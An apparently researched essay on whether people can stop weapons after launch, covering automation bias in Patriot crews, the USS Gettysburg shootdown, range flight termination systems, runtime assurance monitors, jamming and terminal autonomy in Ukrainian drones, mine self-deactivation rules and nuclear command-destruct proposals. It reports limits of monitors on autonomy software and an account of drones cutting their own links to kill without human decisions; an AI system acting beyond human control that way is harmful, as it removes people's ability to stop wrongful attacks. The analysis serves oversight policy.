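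ARI uses driving research to argue that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little more after seven. Based on this range, it proposes a five-second minimum for lethal decisions. The seven-second figure fits Lu and colleagues' findings on the positions of cars, but not their findings on speeds. Speed and direction matter at least as much as position when someone is trying to tell an aircraft from a missile.

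Driving studies may in some respects overstate how long a weapon operator needs to stop an attack. A trained soldier at a console is usually more prepared than a driver who is reading, and pressing a stop button is easier than steering around an obstacle. A soldier who receives a clear order to hold fire may need only a second or two to obey it.

In most other respects the driving figures are probably too low. An alarm alerts the driver to a problem, but a Patriot screen may show a wrong label with no sign of doubt. The operator sees a symbol that represents a computer's interpretation, while a driver can look at the road and rarely has to question whether the object ahead is a car. Drivers also know that braking is usually safe, whereas stopping an interceptor may let a real missile through. These differences affect understanding far more than reaction time, so the driving studies are more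 useful as a lower bound on the time an operator needs than as an estimate of how much time is enough.

Evidence from weapon operators would be better, but research on them was limited, which is partly why ARI used evidence from drivers in 2026. Older laboratory work such as the Tomahawk study measured how well people performed under different workloads, but it didn't establish how many seconds a trained crew needs to find an error in a modern AI system's choice of target.

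### Rare errors and long watches

When real threats are rare, even a very accurate system can have a high share of false alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting that the Defense Science Board examined, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had detected every missile and mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a threat, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The error rate is illustrative, but the result isn't far from Hawley's count of the actual engagements, in which two of the 11 targets were friendly aircraft.

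A crew would have trouble learning this from experience. With thirteen alarms spread across about 60 Patriot units over 30 days, any one crew would rarely see one. Most operators would see thousands of correctly labelled aircraft and perhaps no mistakes, and could reasonably conclude that the system was almost always right. That is true across all flights, but it is a poor guide to whether an alarm is correct, and alarms are the cases where a person has to decide.

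Long watches make this worse. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are very bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and the panic is the crew's scramble to work out what is going on. The crew therefore spends part of that minute working out what an active controller would already know. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

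Training had also narrowed what Patriot officers watched for. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained them for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Those skills might have led someone to ask why an "anti-radiation missile" was on a normal approach to a friendly air base.

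### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, can affect attentive people who are able to do the task themselves. Medical studies can measure this because researchers can record a clinician's own judgement before showing the computer's advice. Kate Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians changed correct decisions to follow wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019).

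Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study closer to weapons, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They asked people to identify enemies and civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, which made their decisions substantially worse. Trained crews might do better, since the participants were volunteers with no lives at stake and the task was deliberately uncertain. But the participants had also formed their own view before hearing from the machine, and the Tornado's crew never had the chance to do that.

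Time pressure plausibly strengthens automation bias, since accepting a recommendation is quicker than checking it. But having more time doesn't remove the bias, because a clinician or a Patriot operator who believes the machine is right will use an extra 30 seconds to check only if training, the display or a colleague gives them a reason to.

The Army changed some of this after 2003. It added oversight to engagement decisions, trained soldiers on incidents like the shootdowns, and taught them how to question the system's labels. Hawley thought perhaps the most important change was accepting that the system isn't always right. But he reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET that compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, also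 found that organisations can reduce the bias but that mishaps can still happen, especially when people are under stress.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reviewed 28 air-defence systems and argued that, besides being able to abort, an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets and what is happening around it, and be able to scrutinise its choices. At the least, the crew that shot down the Tornado didn't fully understand the situation, because they couldn't see the wider airspace. Bode and Watts described operators in such jobs as unintentionally "set up to fail", and doubted that even stringent training could solve the problem.

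Too little trust is also dangerous. Hawley supported highly automated operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, where crews that check each engagement could be overwhelmed. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to scrutinize it more closely, which is difficult if they rarely see it make a mistake. Exercises can expose them to mistakes, but only the kinds that the exercise designers thought to include.

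## How is the ability to abort built into a weapon?

An operator who recognises a mistake after launch can stop the attack only with a current picture of the target, a link to carry the abort command, a weapon that can carry it out, and a safe way to end the flight. As an illustration, if each of these worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 81% of the time.

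### From the picture to the command

The picture may come from a camera in the weapon's nose, its guidance radar, or another aircraft overhead. As the weapon approaches, a nose camera shows the target in more detail but less of the surroundings. With a 10-degree field of view (again illustrative), the camera covers a strip about 350 metres wide from 2 kilometres away and 87 metres wide from 500 metres. A second camera high above the target can keep the wide view, provided someone is watching its feed.

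The link has to carry video to the operator and commands to the weapon. A stop command can be very short and needs far less capacity than video, so engineers can give it a separate channel that still works when the video breaks up. The receiver also has to check that the command came from an authorised operator. It helps if the weapon sends back a confirmation, because otherwise the operator can't tell whether to send the command again or warn people near the target.

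Some weapons can be aborted without a radio link. A laser-guided missile follows a spot of laser light that an aircrew or a soldier holds on the target. To call off the attack, they can move the spot to empty ground, and the missile will follow if it still has time to turn.

A stop command needs priority over the software that steers the weapon towards its target until the end of the flight, or that software could override it. This is harder to guarantee when a force can replace the software. Gerald Mako's article *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes an April 2026 test in which an aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software during a single flight. It is safer to keep the stop function separate from all such packages, because a function built into one might work differently, or not at all, once another took over.

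Mako also describes "runtime assurance", in which a separate monitor watches the autonomy software as it runs and keeps it within limits that engineers have tested. If necessary, the monitor switches the aircraft to a fallback mode or hands control back to a person. If a weapon leaves its permitted area, the monitor can react much faster than an operator. But it can check only what its designers have specified. A weapon that flies perfectly towards a wrongly identified vehicle may break none of the monitor's rules, so a person still has to catch that error.

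### Ending the flight safely

The table compares five ways to end an attack after launch.

| Outcome | What it leaves on the ground | How late it can work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climb and circle again | Nothing at first, though the weapon still has to come down somewhere | Until the weapon has no room to turn or pull up |
| Fly to a chosen empty area | A crater or an unexploded warhead, in a place that someone has chosen | Until the area is out of reach |
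| Disarm the fuze | Damage from the collision, and an unexploded warhead | Possibly within the last second |
| Self-destruct | Falling fragments along the flight path, perhaps with burning fuel | Until the blast or fragments would reach the people it is meant to spare |
| Return and land | Nothing | While the weapon has enough fuel to get back |

The ways of aborting that do the least damage generally take the most time. Returning to base may require enough fuel for many more minutes of flight, and few weapons can land at all. Anduril, a US defence company, says its Roadrunner interceptor, a small jet-powered drone, can fly back and land upright if it isn't needed. Most loitering munitions are built for a single flight, so one that circles again instead of attacking must still come down somewhere.

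An unpowered bomb can't circle, but it may be able to glide to an empty area if it is high enough. A bomb that glides four metres forward for every metre it falls could reach a field 12 kilometres away if it starts from a height of 3,000 metres, but only 1.2 kilometres away if it starts from 300 metres. Planners have to choose the field before launch and have some reason to think it will still be empty.

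Disarming the fuze can work very late because the weapon doesn't have to change course. How much harm this prevents depends on the weapon's weight and speed. A 250-kilogram bomb travelling at 250 metres per second carries about 7.8 million joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy in 2 kilograms of TNT. Disarming it would spare people some distance away, but not the passengers in a train carriage it hit. A 2.5-kilogram munition diving at 40 metres per second carries about 2,000 joules. It could still kill someone it struck, but a person indoors would have a good chance of surviving. In both cases, someone has to find the unexploded warhead and make it safe.

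Self-destruction works best high above empty land or sea. The fragments keep much of the weapon's forward speed, so they travel beyond the point where it explodes. Many interceptors destroy aircraft by exploding close to them, so a destruct command that arrives once the missile is that close may destroy the aircraft anyway.

An operator with three seconds left can't choose among five outcomes. A sensible design would have one stop button and let the weapon select the best outcome still available, using a ranking people set beforehand. A loitering munition might circle again if there is time to pull out of the dive, and otherwise disarm the fuze and steer as far from the target as possible. The ranking should depend on location, since an explosion in the air may be acceptable over the sea but very dangerous over a town.

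### What existing weapons allow

The Javelin anti-tank missile, a common fire-and-forget weapon, steers itself using a heat-sensing camera. The gunner can take cover immediately after firing but can't stop the missile. The Israeli company Rafael makes the Spike LR for much the same job, but this missile trails an optical fibre behind it. According to Rafael, the gunner can watch through the missile's camera and change the target or abort during the flight. The ability to abort comes largely from this fibre, but keeping that option occupies the gunner until impact.

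BAE Systems, which makes guided weapons, defends the fire-and-forget approach by arguing that human decisions and communication are too slow for the few seconds of terminal homing, the last part of the flight, when a weapon steers itself into its target. This is a good reason to automate the steering, which may need many corrections every second. It is a weaker reason to leave out a stop command, which a person has to send only once and might send well before the last few seconds. BAE also argues that weapons have to work where communication is limited. That is a reason not to rely on a link, but a weapon can have a link without needing it to reach the target.

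Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) designed the Harpy, a loitering munition, to search for enemy radars, home in on their signals and destroy them without an operator's help. Its successor, the Harop, adds a camera and a two-way link, which IAI says let an operator choose the target, watch the dive, abort it and send the munition back to circling. The people who launch a Harpy have to make sure beforehand that every radar it might find is a lawful target. Harop operators can also check during the flight, if they are paying attention and the link holds.

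AeroVironment, the US maker of the much smaller Switchblade, advertises a similar "wave-off" feature, which lets the operator break off an attack and then send the munition at the same target or another one. The company presents this as a way to avoid harming civilians. That is plausible, because an operator who can try again has less reason to press on with a doubtful attack. But the Switchblade 300 can fly for only about 15 minutes, so an operator can't keep waving it off for long.

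Operators have much more time to stop a Tactical Tomahawk. According to the US Navy, it flies at about 880 kilometres per hour and has a range of about 1,600 kilometres, so a full-range flight takes nearly two hours. The Navy says operators can use a satellite link to redirect it to one of 15 alternative targets stored in its memory or to new coordinates, and can have it circle over an area. Changing the target stops the first attack but leaves a live warhead in the air, and if no other target is suitable, someone has to find a safe place for it. Operators depend mostly on other sensors to learn that the original target has changed, because the missile is far from that target for most of its flight.

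Long-range air-defence missiles often have a link for a different reason. Their targets move, so the launcher has to keep correcting the missile's course. The US Navy's SM-2 receives corrections from the ship in mid-flight, and near the end most versions home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. The ship's involvement almost until impact gives its crew a technical means of influencing the missile after launch. The newer SM-6 carries its own radar transmitter, so it can rely less on the ship in the last seconds.

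### The USS Gettysburg

An in-flight abort is of little use if the people who know about a mistake can't get an order to the people who can send the abort command. In December 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces from Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet, and the second narrowly missed the other.

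The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The Washington Times (2025) reported from it that operators who had just come on shift in the ship's combat information centre didn't know that the ship's friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment was faulty, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown aircraft. The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces had been firing at the group that night. As with the British Tornado in 2003, the IFF check failed and the crew mistook a friendly aircraft on its way to land for a missile.

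Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes the report at length, puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived.

The strike group's staff got their first warning at 11:25, when their military lawyer noticed friendly-aircraft symbols on something the group had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." To save the first jet, someone would have had to connect these warnings to a missile already in the air and get a destruct order to the cruiser before the missile hit. The public accounts don't give the missile's flight time, but there were probably only seconds left, if any.

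With the second jet, unlike the first, there was time to cancel the launch. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second jet's crew was about a minute behind the first and saw the first missile explode, then the second leave the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

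Once the second missile was in flight, the right order was "hold fire", which in US usage includes destroying missiles already in the air. But the investigation found that the battle watch captain, who was following events for the admiral, gave no order to "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire" for almost five minutes. By then the missile had long since exploded in the water. The jet's pilot had used the afterburners to try to outrun it, and the crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

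It is unclear why the second missile missed. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", but doesn't explain how or name anyone who did it. The burned-out motor doesn't explain the miss, because missiles of this kind normally coast for part of their flight. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, calls it a "near miss" and mentions no abort. Someone on the cruiser could have acted without an order from the strike group, but nothing in these accounts shows that anyone did, so it would be a mistake to cite the missile as a successful in-flight abort.

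The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but never fired at it. The War Zone reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same general type, gave a similar account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the investigation came out. He wrote that someone on the carrier had said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough to be heard. A stop order is unreliable if it depends on a voice getting through on a busy circuit. A dedicated alarm that several people could trigger might have worked better, but it could also stop fire against a real missile.

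Eyer also described an automatic safeguard in which the ship's system sends the target an encrypted IFF query before each launch and won't fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He believed that some replies got stuck in the ship's software that night. This was his informed opinion, not an official finding, but the investigation did confirm that the ship's IFF equipment had repeatedly failed, sometimes by not displaying encrypted replies. If he was right, a fault in the equipment that helped cause the mistake also disabled the safeguard.

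Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, and put most of the blame on the commanding officer. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat software, according to The War Zone. It also introduced 15 training initiatives. Both the software fixes and the training seem necessary, since better IFF would have made the mistake less likely but wouldn't have shortened the five minutes without an order.

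### Stop systems on test ranges

Engineers have long built much more dependable stop functions for missile tests. A test missile that veers off course could hit a town, so US ranges generally require a flight termination system, separate from the missile's guidance, on any missile that could leave the safe area. A safety officer follows the flight on independent tracking equipment and sends a command if the missile crosses a preset boundary. A receiver on board decodes the command and sets off a small charge, which typically cuts open the rocket motor to stop its thrust. On a drone, the system may instead shut off the engine and force the aircraft down.

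The common standard for US military ranges, Range Commanders Council document 319, calls for a system reliability of 0.999, or no more than one failure in 1,000 uses, supported by evidence at a 95% confidence level. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same figure for commercial rockets whose failure could do the most damage.

It is impractical to show this by testing complete systems alone. A system that worked exactly 99.9% of the time would have a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row, and testers would need 2,995 tests without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. Engineers instead combine analysis with duplicate equipment and demanding tests of each component. They expose parts to more heat, shock and vibration than they expect in flight, test samples from each production batch, and check the installed system again shortly before launch.

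Much of an abort system's reliability comes from duplication. If one chain of receiver, battery and charge works 97% of the time, two independent chains both fail in 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of cases, so at least one works 99.91% of the time. This holds only if the chains are independent. A shared battery or software error could disable both, just as one fault could affect both the picture and the safeguard on the Gettysburg.

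The range standard shows that a force can specify, build and test a very reliable stop function. That doesn't mean every weapon could carry one cheaply. Test missiles often carry the termination equipment where the warhead would go. A combat weapon needs that space, may fly beyond the range of the safety officer's transmitter, and comes down among people who haven't been evacuated. For small munitions, a cheaper, less reliable system might still prevent many deaths.

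The safety officer also has an easier decision than a weapon operator. On a range, the officer only has to decide whether the missile has crossed a line, which a computer can do. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with an automated termination system since 2017. A weapon operator has to decide whether the target is the right one, and more reliable hardware can't settle that.

In a June 2017 missile-defence test, an SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself in flight instead of hitting its ballistic missile target. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a sailor managing the data link had wrongly marked the target as friendly, which triggered the self-destruct. The review was still under way when it was published, but the Missile Defense Agency had already ruled out the interceptor and the ship's combat system as the root cause. The stop function apparently worked as designed,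 but in combat the same mistake would have let a ballistic missile through.

### Stopping many weapons at once

When one operator supervises a group of weapons, the stop command has to specify what it applies to. That choice affects how quickly the operator can act and how many sound attacks the command stops along with the bad one.

| Command | When it is useful | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
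| Stop this weapon | One munition has a fault | Another munition may attack the same target |
| Stop attacks on this target | The group has misidentified something | Every weapon has to agree on which object it is |
| Stop attacks in this area | Civilians have entered a street | It also spares real targets there |
| Stop everything | The operator doubts the whole operation | It ends every attack, including the sound ones |

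The first problem is that other weapons in a network may replace one that aborts. BAE Systems promotes weapons that share targets, set priorities among them and coordinate their strikes. In such a group, a munition that aborts looks much like one that has been shot down. An operator who wants to protect a bus therefore has to put it off limits to the whole group, and every weapon has to receive that message.

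Selecting weapons one at a time also takes too long. Suppose that 12 munitions are in the air and five are diving towards a crowded market. If the operator needs 4 seconds to find and cancel each attack, the fifth command goes out after 20 seconds. Drawing a circle around the market might take 4 seconds and stop all five at once. These times are illustrative and don't include the time the operator takes to notice the problem.

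Larger groups also need more reliable stop functions. If each weapon responds to a stop command 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 weapons in a group will respond only about 61% of the time. At the range standard of 99.9%, all 50 will respond 95% of the time. But the failures won't be independent, because the weapons probably share a design, a network and a software version. Most stop commands might then work, while a rare fault leaves all 50 weapons flying. Testing one weapon many times would reveal little about that risk, so a force has to test the whole group together.

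The operator needs to know which weapons have carried out the abort command. A display that reports 47 confirmations out of 50 is useful only if it also shows where the other three are heading. Designers also need to plan where the weapons go after an abort. Fifty munitions that all climb and circle at the same height may collide, and a field that is suitable for one unexploded warhead may be unsuitable for 50. Designers can assign different heights and landing areas in advance, but this takes more airspace and empty land than many battlefields have.

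There is little public evidence on how well people can do this with current weapons. Mako reports a four-hour flight in February 2026 in which a person on the ground supervised a single aircraft running Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software and could intervene at any time. He warns that having a human on the loop doesn't guarantee sustained judgement when an operator supervises several systems at a high tempo. The missile and drone experiments with human operators are consistent with his warning.

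A force can make the operator's task easier by spacing out the attacks. If 12 munitions arrive together, they all enter their last ten seconds at once, and an operator who learns of a mistake from the first explosion can't stop the rest. If they arrive 30 seconds apart, the operator has some chance of stopping the second and a good chance of stopping the other ten. But the attack then takes five and a half minutes, which gives the people under attack time to move, hide or shoot back.

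## What should a weapon do when no stop command can reach it?

A stop button does nothing once a weapon is out of contact. Hills, distance, a broken antenna or enemy jamming (radio noise that drowns out a signal) can cut the link. The weapon then follows its lost-link default, which is what its designers programmed it to do when it stops receiving commands.

The weapon must first detect that the link has been lost. It can't infer this from silence alone, because an operator who is satisfied with the attack may also send nothing. The ground station can instead send a short signal at regular intervals, and the weapon can treat the link as lost if none arrives within a set time. For example, a munition flying at 40 metres per second would travel 400 metres before a ten-second limit expired. A one-second limit would make it react sooner, but it would also react whenever a hill blocked the signal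 for more than a second.

### Five defaults

Every default risks an attack that nobody can stop, a mission that the enemy can end by jamming, or both.

| Default | If the attack is a mistake | If the enemy jams the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | It goes ahead and nobody can stop it | The mission goes on |
| Circle and wait | The operator may regain contact in time to stop it | The enemy gains time, and ends the mission if the jamming outlasts the fuel |
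| Return | It doesn't happen, if the weapon can find its way back | The mission ends, but the force may keep the weapon |
| Disarm | The warhead doesn't explode, though the weapon still hits something | The mission ends, and the enemy may find the weapon |
| Self-destruct | The target survives if the weapon is far enough away, but fragments fall on whatever is below | The mission ends and the force loses the weapon |

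Circling only postpones the choice, because the weapon needs a second default for when its fuel or battery runs low.

Suppose that 100 munitions are flying towards military vehicles, the enemy jams 60 of them near the end of their flight, and operators would have called off 5% of the attacks, perhaps because a bus had stopped beside the target. If the jammed munitions continue, they carry out 57 sound attacks and three that operators would have stopped. If they disarm, the force avoids the three mistakes but loses the 57 sound attacks. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the enemy's response. If the enemy finds that jamming saves its vehicles, it will probably jam more munitions next time.

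The default can also change during the flight. Continuing to fly is much less dangerous than continuing to attack, so a drone that hasn't yet chosen a target can cross a jammed area and regain contact on the other side. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that, when it loses satellite navigation, can fly on until the signal returns or go home. The choice is harder once the drone is a few seconds from its target.

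### The last stretch in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often straight into a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, explains why the end of the flight is difficult. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the link often fails where the pilot has to steer most precisely. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the signal gets through, it may arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

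Developers have therefore made software fly the last stretch. With VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, the pilot finds the target on the screen, confirms it and switches on the lock. The drone then flies to the selected point without further input. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

Interviewees told CSIS that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Some of the interviewees sell these systems, and the figures don't come from a controlled trial. One developer CSIS interviewed also appears in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, where he cites a rise from 20% to 80% in preliminary results from a single brigade. But even a much smaller gain would give a force a strong reason to automate the last stretch of an attack.

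The technology came into large-scale use on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the online publication Trench Art. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach of long-range drones.

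### After the lock

For a drone of this kind, the abort window opens when the pilot locks on to a target. It may close when the drone enters the jammed area, well before it is too close to the target to turn away.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a module that guides a drone over the final 400 to 500 metres. Suppose a drone locks on at 500 metres, flies at an illustrative 25 metres per second and loses its link 300 metres from the target. It takes 20 seconds to reach the target, but a stop command can reach it only during the first 8. If the operator needs 5 seconds to notice a change and decide, and the picture and the command each take 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator can stop the attack only if the change happens within 2.6 seconds of the lock. If the picture and command delays add up to 2 or 3 seconds, as they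 may in Ukraine, that period shrinks to one second or zero.

Locking on from farther away helps the pilot hit the target, but it doesn't necessarily give the pilot more time to abort. If jamming reaches the point where the pilot locks on, the pilot can't call off the attack after that.

The pilot still chose the target, so these drones resemble fire-and-forget missiles more than fully autonomous weapons. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, Reuters) reports that Ukraine has said a human must make any decision to strike. But the software may refine the human's choice. A pilot told Reuters that his guidance system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects, and would adjust to a car after he marked a point during the approach. This is useful if he marked the point slightly wrong, but could be dangerous if another car is nearby.

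A drone's target lock can also shift to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A pilot without a link to the drone can't correct such an error, even if a second drone overhead shows it clearly.

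Some software can break off an attack by itself. FLIR, which sells this technology, writes in its white paper *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* that traditional systems fly at the locked target until they hit it or lose track of it. FLIR's newer method keeps checking tracking quality, the angle of approach and other limits, and can circle or try again if something is wrong. That might have helped the Lancet but, like runtime assurance, it may not catch a wrongly chosen target. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the Kyiv Independent that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian was still an unsolved problem.

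Ukrainian forces reportedly closed the abort window on purpose in a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, though Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's account that ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human decision on each attack. The account conflicts with Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews in 2026 and concluded that no such complete system existed. If the test happened as described, no stop command could have reached the drones after they cut the link, even without Russian jamming.

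### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic cable protects a drone's control link from jamming and leaves the decision with the pilot. Like the Spike missile, the drone trails a thin glass fibre that carries commands and video. An expert quoted in Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next-level fibre-optic drones which avoid electronic jamming* said that breaking the fibre was really the only way to interrupt the signal.

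The table applies the earlier illustrative figures to both kinds of drone, on the assumption that each can turn away by a safe 20 metres in 2 seconds.

| | Radio link, jammed near the target | Fibre-optic cable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last moment a stop command can arrive and work | 12 s before impact | 2 s before impact |
| Delays, plus time to notice and decide | 5.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Latest change the operator can answer | 17.4 s before impact | 7.4 s before impact |

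The cable gives the operator another ten seconds in this example.

The cable has drawbacks. A longer one needs a heavier reel, which leaves less weight for the warhead, and UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped* also lists lower speed and sensitivity to extreme weather. The typical range in most Ukrainian units is 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), though some teams fly much farther. An officer told the newspaper that the state directly supplied at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones that units needed.

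Cables also break, so these drones still need a default action for when the link is lost. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils Dual-Control FPV Drone That Stays Online* describes a drone with a backup radio. The manufacturer had built a batch of ten of these drones for field tests. The radio is meant to let the pilot finish the mission after the fibre fails, but it could also carry an order to abort.

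An abort window protects people only if the pilot wants to use it. NDTV's *Russia's 'Human Safaris' Are Bringing Terror To Ukraine's Frontline Cities* reports that Russian forces have flown FPV drones against civilians in Kherson. Live video lets the operators watch their targets and decide moments before impact whether to strike, but a clear picture and a reliable link also make the attack easier for a pilot who intends to kill a civilian.

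### Mines that end themselves

Navies faced the problem of lost control more than a century ago with mines. A crew that releases a floating mine and sails away can't call it back, and the mine may drift into a merchant ship. States agreed on a default in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907. Article 1, as published by the US State Department, bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

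The rule for unanchored mines is in effect a lost-link default with a deadline. The mine may stay dangerous for up to an hour after control ends, but then has to disarm without a command. An hour is still a long time in a busy shipping lane, because a mine drifting at 2 kilometres per hour (an illustrative speed) could travel 2 kilometres before it became harmless.

A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law, the rules that states accept through their general practice. The convention covers only automatic contact mines, so it excludes modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. Its wording would also exclude CAPTOR, which listened for submarines and released a torpedo.

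For mines on land, states later set numerical limits. *Amended Protocol II* (1996; text from UNMAS) is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. It requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. A self-destruct mechanism destroys the mine automatically. As a backup, self-deactivation makes the mine inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

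No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism and its backup fail independently, the backup can fail in no more than 1% of cases, because 10% of 1% is one in 1,000. US test ranges also require 99.9% reliability from their flight termination systems, but those have to work within seconds.

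The protocol allows human supervision instead of a timer. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines don't have to meet the self-destruct limits if they are in a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor, and if the force clears them before it leaves. If enemy action makes this impossible, the force doesn't have to comply until it regains control of the area. Until then, civilians nearby may be exposed to mines that have no timer and that no one is guarding.

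The rules are looser for anti-vehicle mines. The protocol requires those scattered from a distance to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no limit on their failure rate.

A 30-day limit would not stop an FPV drone from hitting the wrong car, because its flight ends within an hour. A backup that works without a signal is the more useful precedent. A drone that misses its target and lands intact could lose the ability to detonate when its battery runs out, even if its radio and software no longer work. According to Small Wars Journal, the talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention had produced no binding rules by August 2026.

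### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

A timer that disarms a mine after an hour would not work for a nuclear missile launched by mistake, because the missile would reach its target first. Someone would have to stop it in flight. The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) proposed a system for this in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. Range safety officers could already destroy test missiles, but the United States had no such control over its armed ones. In 1971 it had agreed with the Soviet Union that a country whose nuclear weapon was involved in an accident would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon.

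In Frankel's design, early-warning satellites and sensors near the silos report a launch. The people with authority to launch decide whether to abort, and if they do, a satellite relays a coded destruct signal to the missile. Identifying an unauthorised launch could easily take longer than the boost phase, when the rocket motors are burning, so he wanted the missile to be able to destroy itself later, high above the earth.

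Disarming the warhead would be simpler, but Frankel thought it couldn't be the only method. The country under threat would see a missile coming and couldn't tell that it was harmless, so it might retaliate. The launching country would have to warn that country at once and destroy the missile in a way that country could verify. Because cruise missiles fly for hours, they could also turn towards an empty ocean and climb to where the other side could observe them more easily.

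The main objection to command-destruct systems was that an enemy might capture the destruct command and use it against a real strike. According to a passage by Eric Schlosser in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put these systems on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets could detonate them all in flight.

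Frankel replied that the command would be a random number, so intercepting other messages wouldn't help an enemy work it out. Guessing would almost certainly fail too if the missile accepted only a few attempts. A code of 32 ones and zeros has about 4.3 billion combinations, so 100 guesses would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Frankel also suggested limiting what a spy could steal by storing codes for different missiles at separate centres, or dividing each code between several.

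Frankel accepted that no design could eliminate the risk of espionage, so he added a second command that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Leaders could send it once they had made an irrevocable decision to attack, and a stolen destruct code would then be useless. This is a strong answer to the fear of losing the whole force, but if leaders later learned that they had launched because of a false alarm, they couldn't stop any missile that had received the second command. Frankel therefore said leaders should not be free to send it after a launch on warning, which a country makes before enemy missiles have landed.

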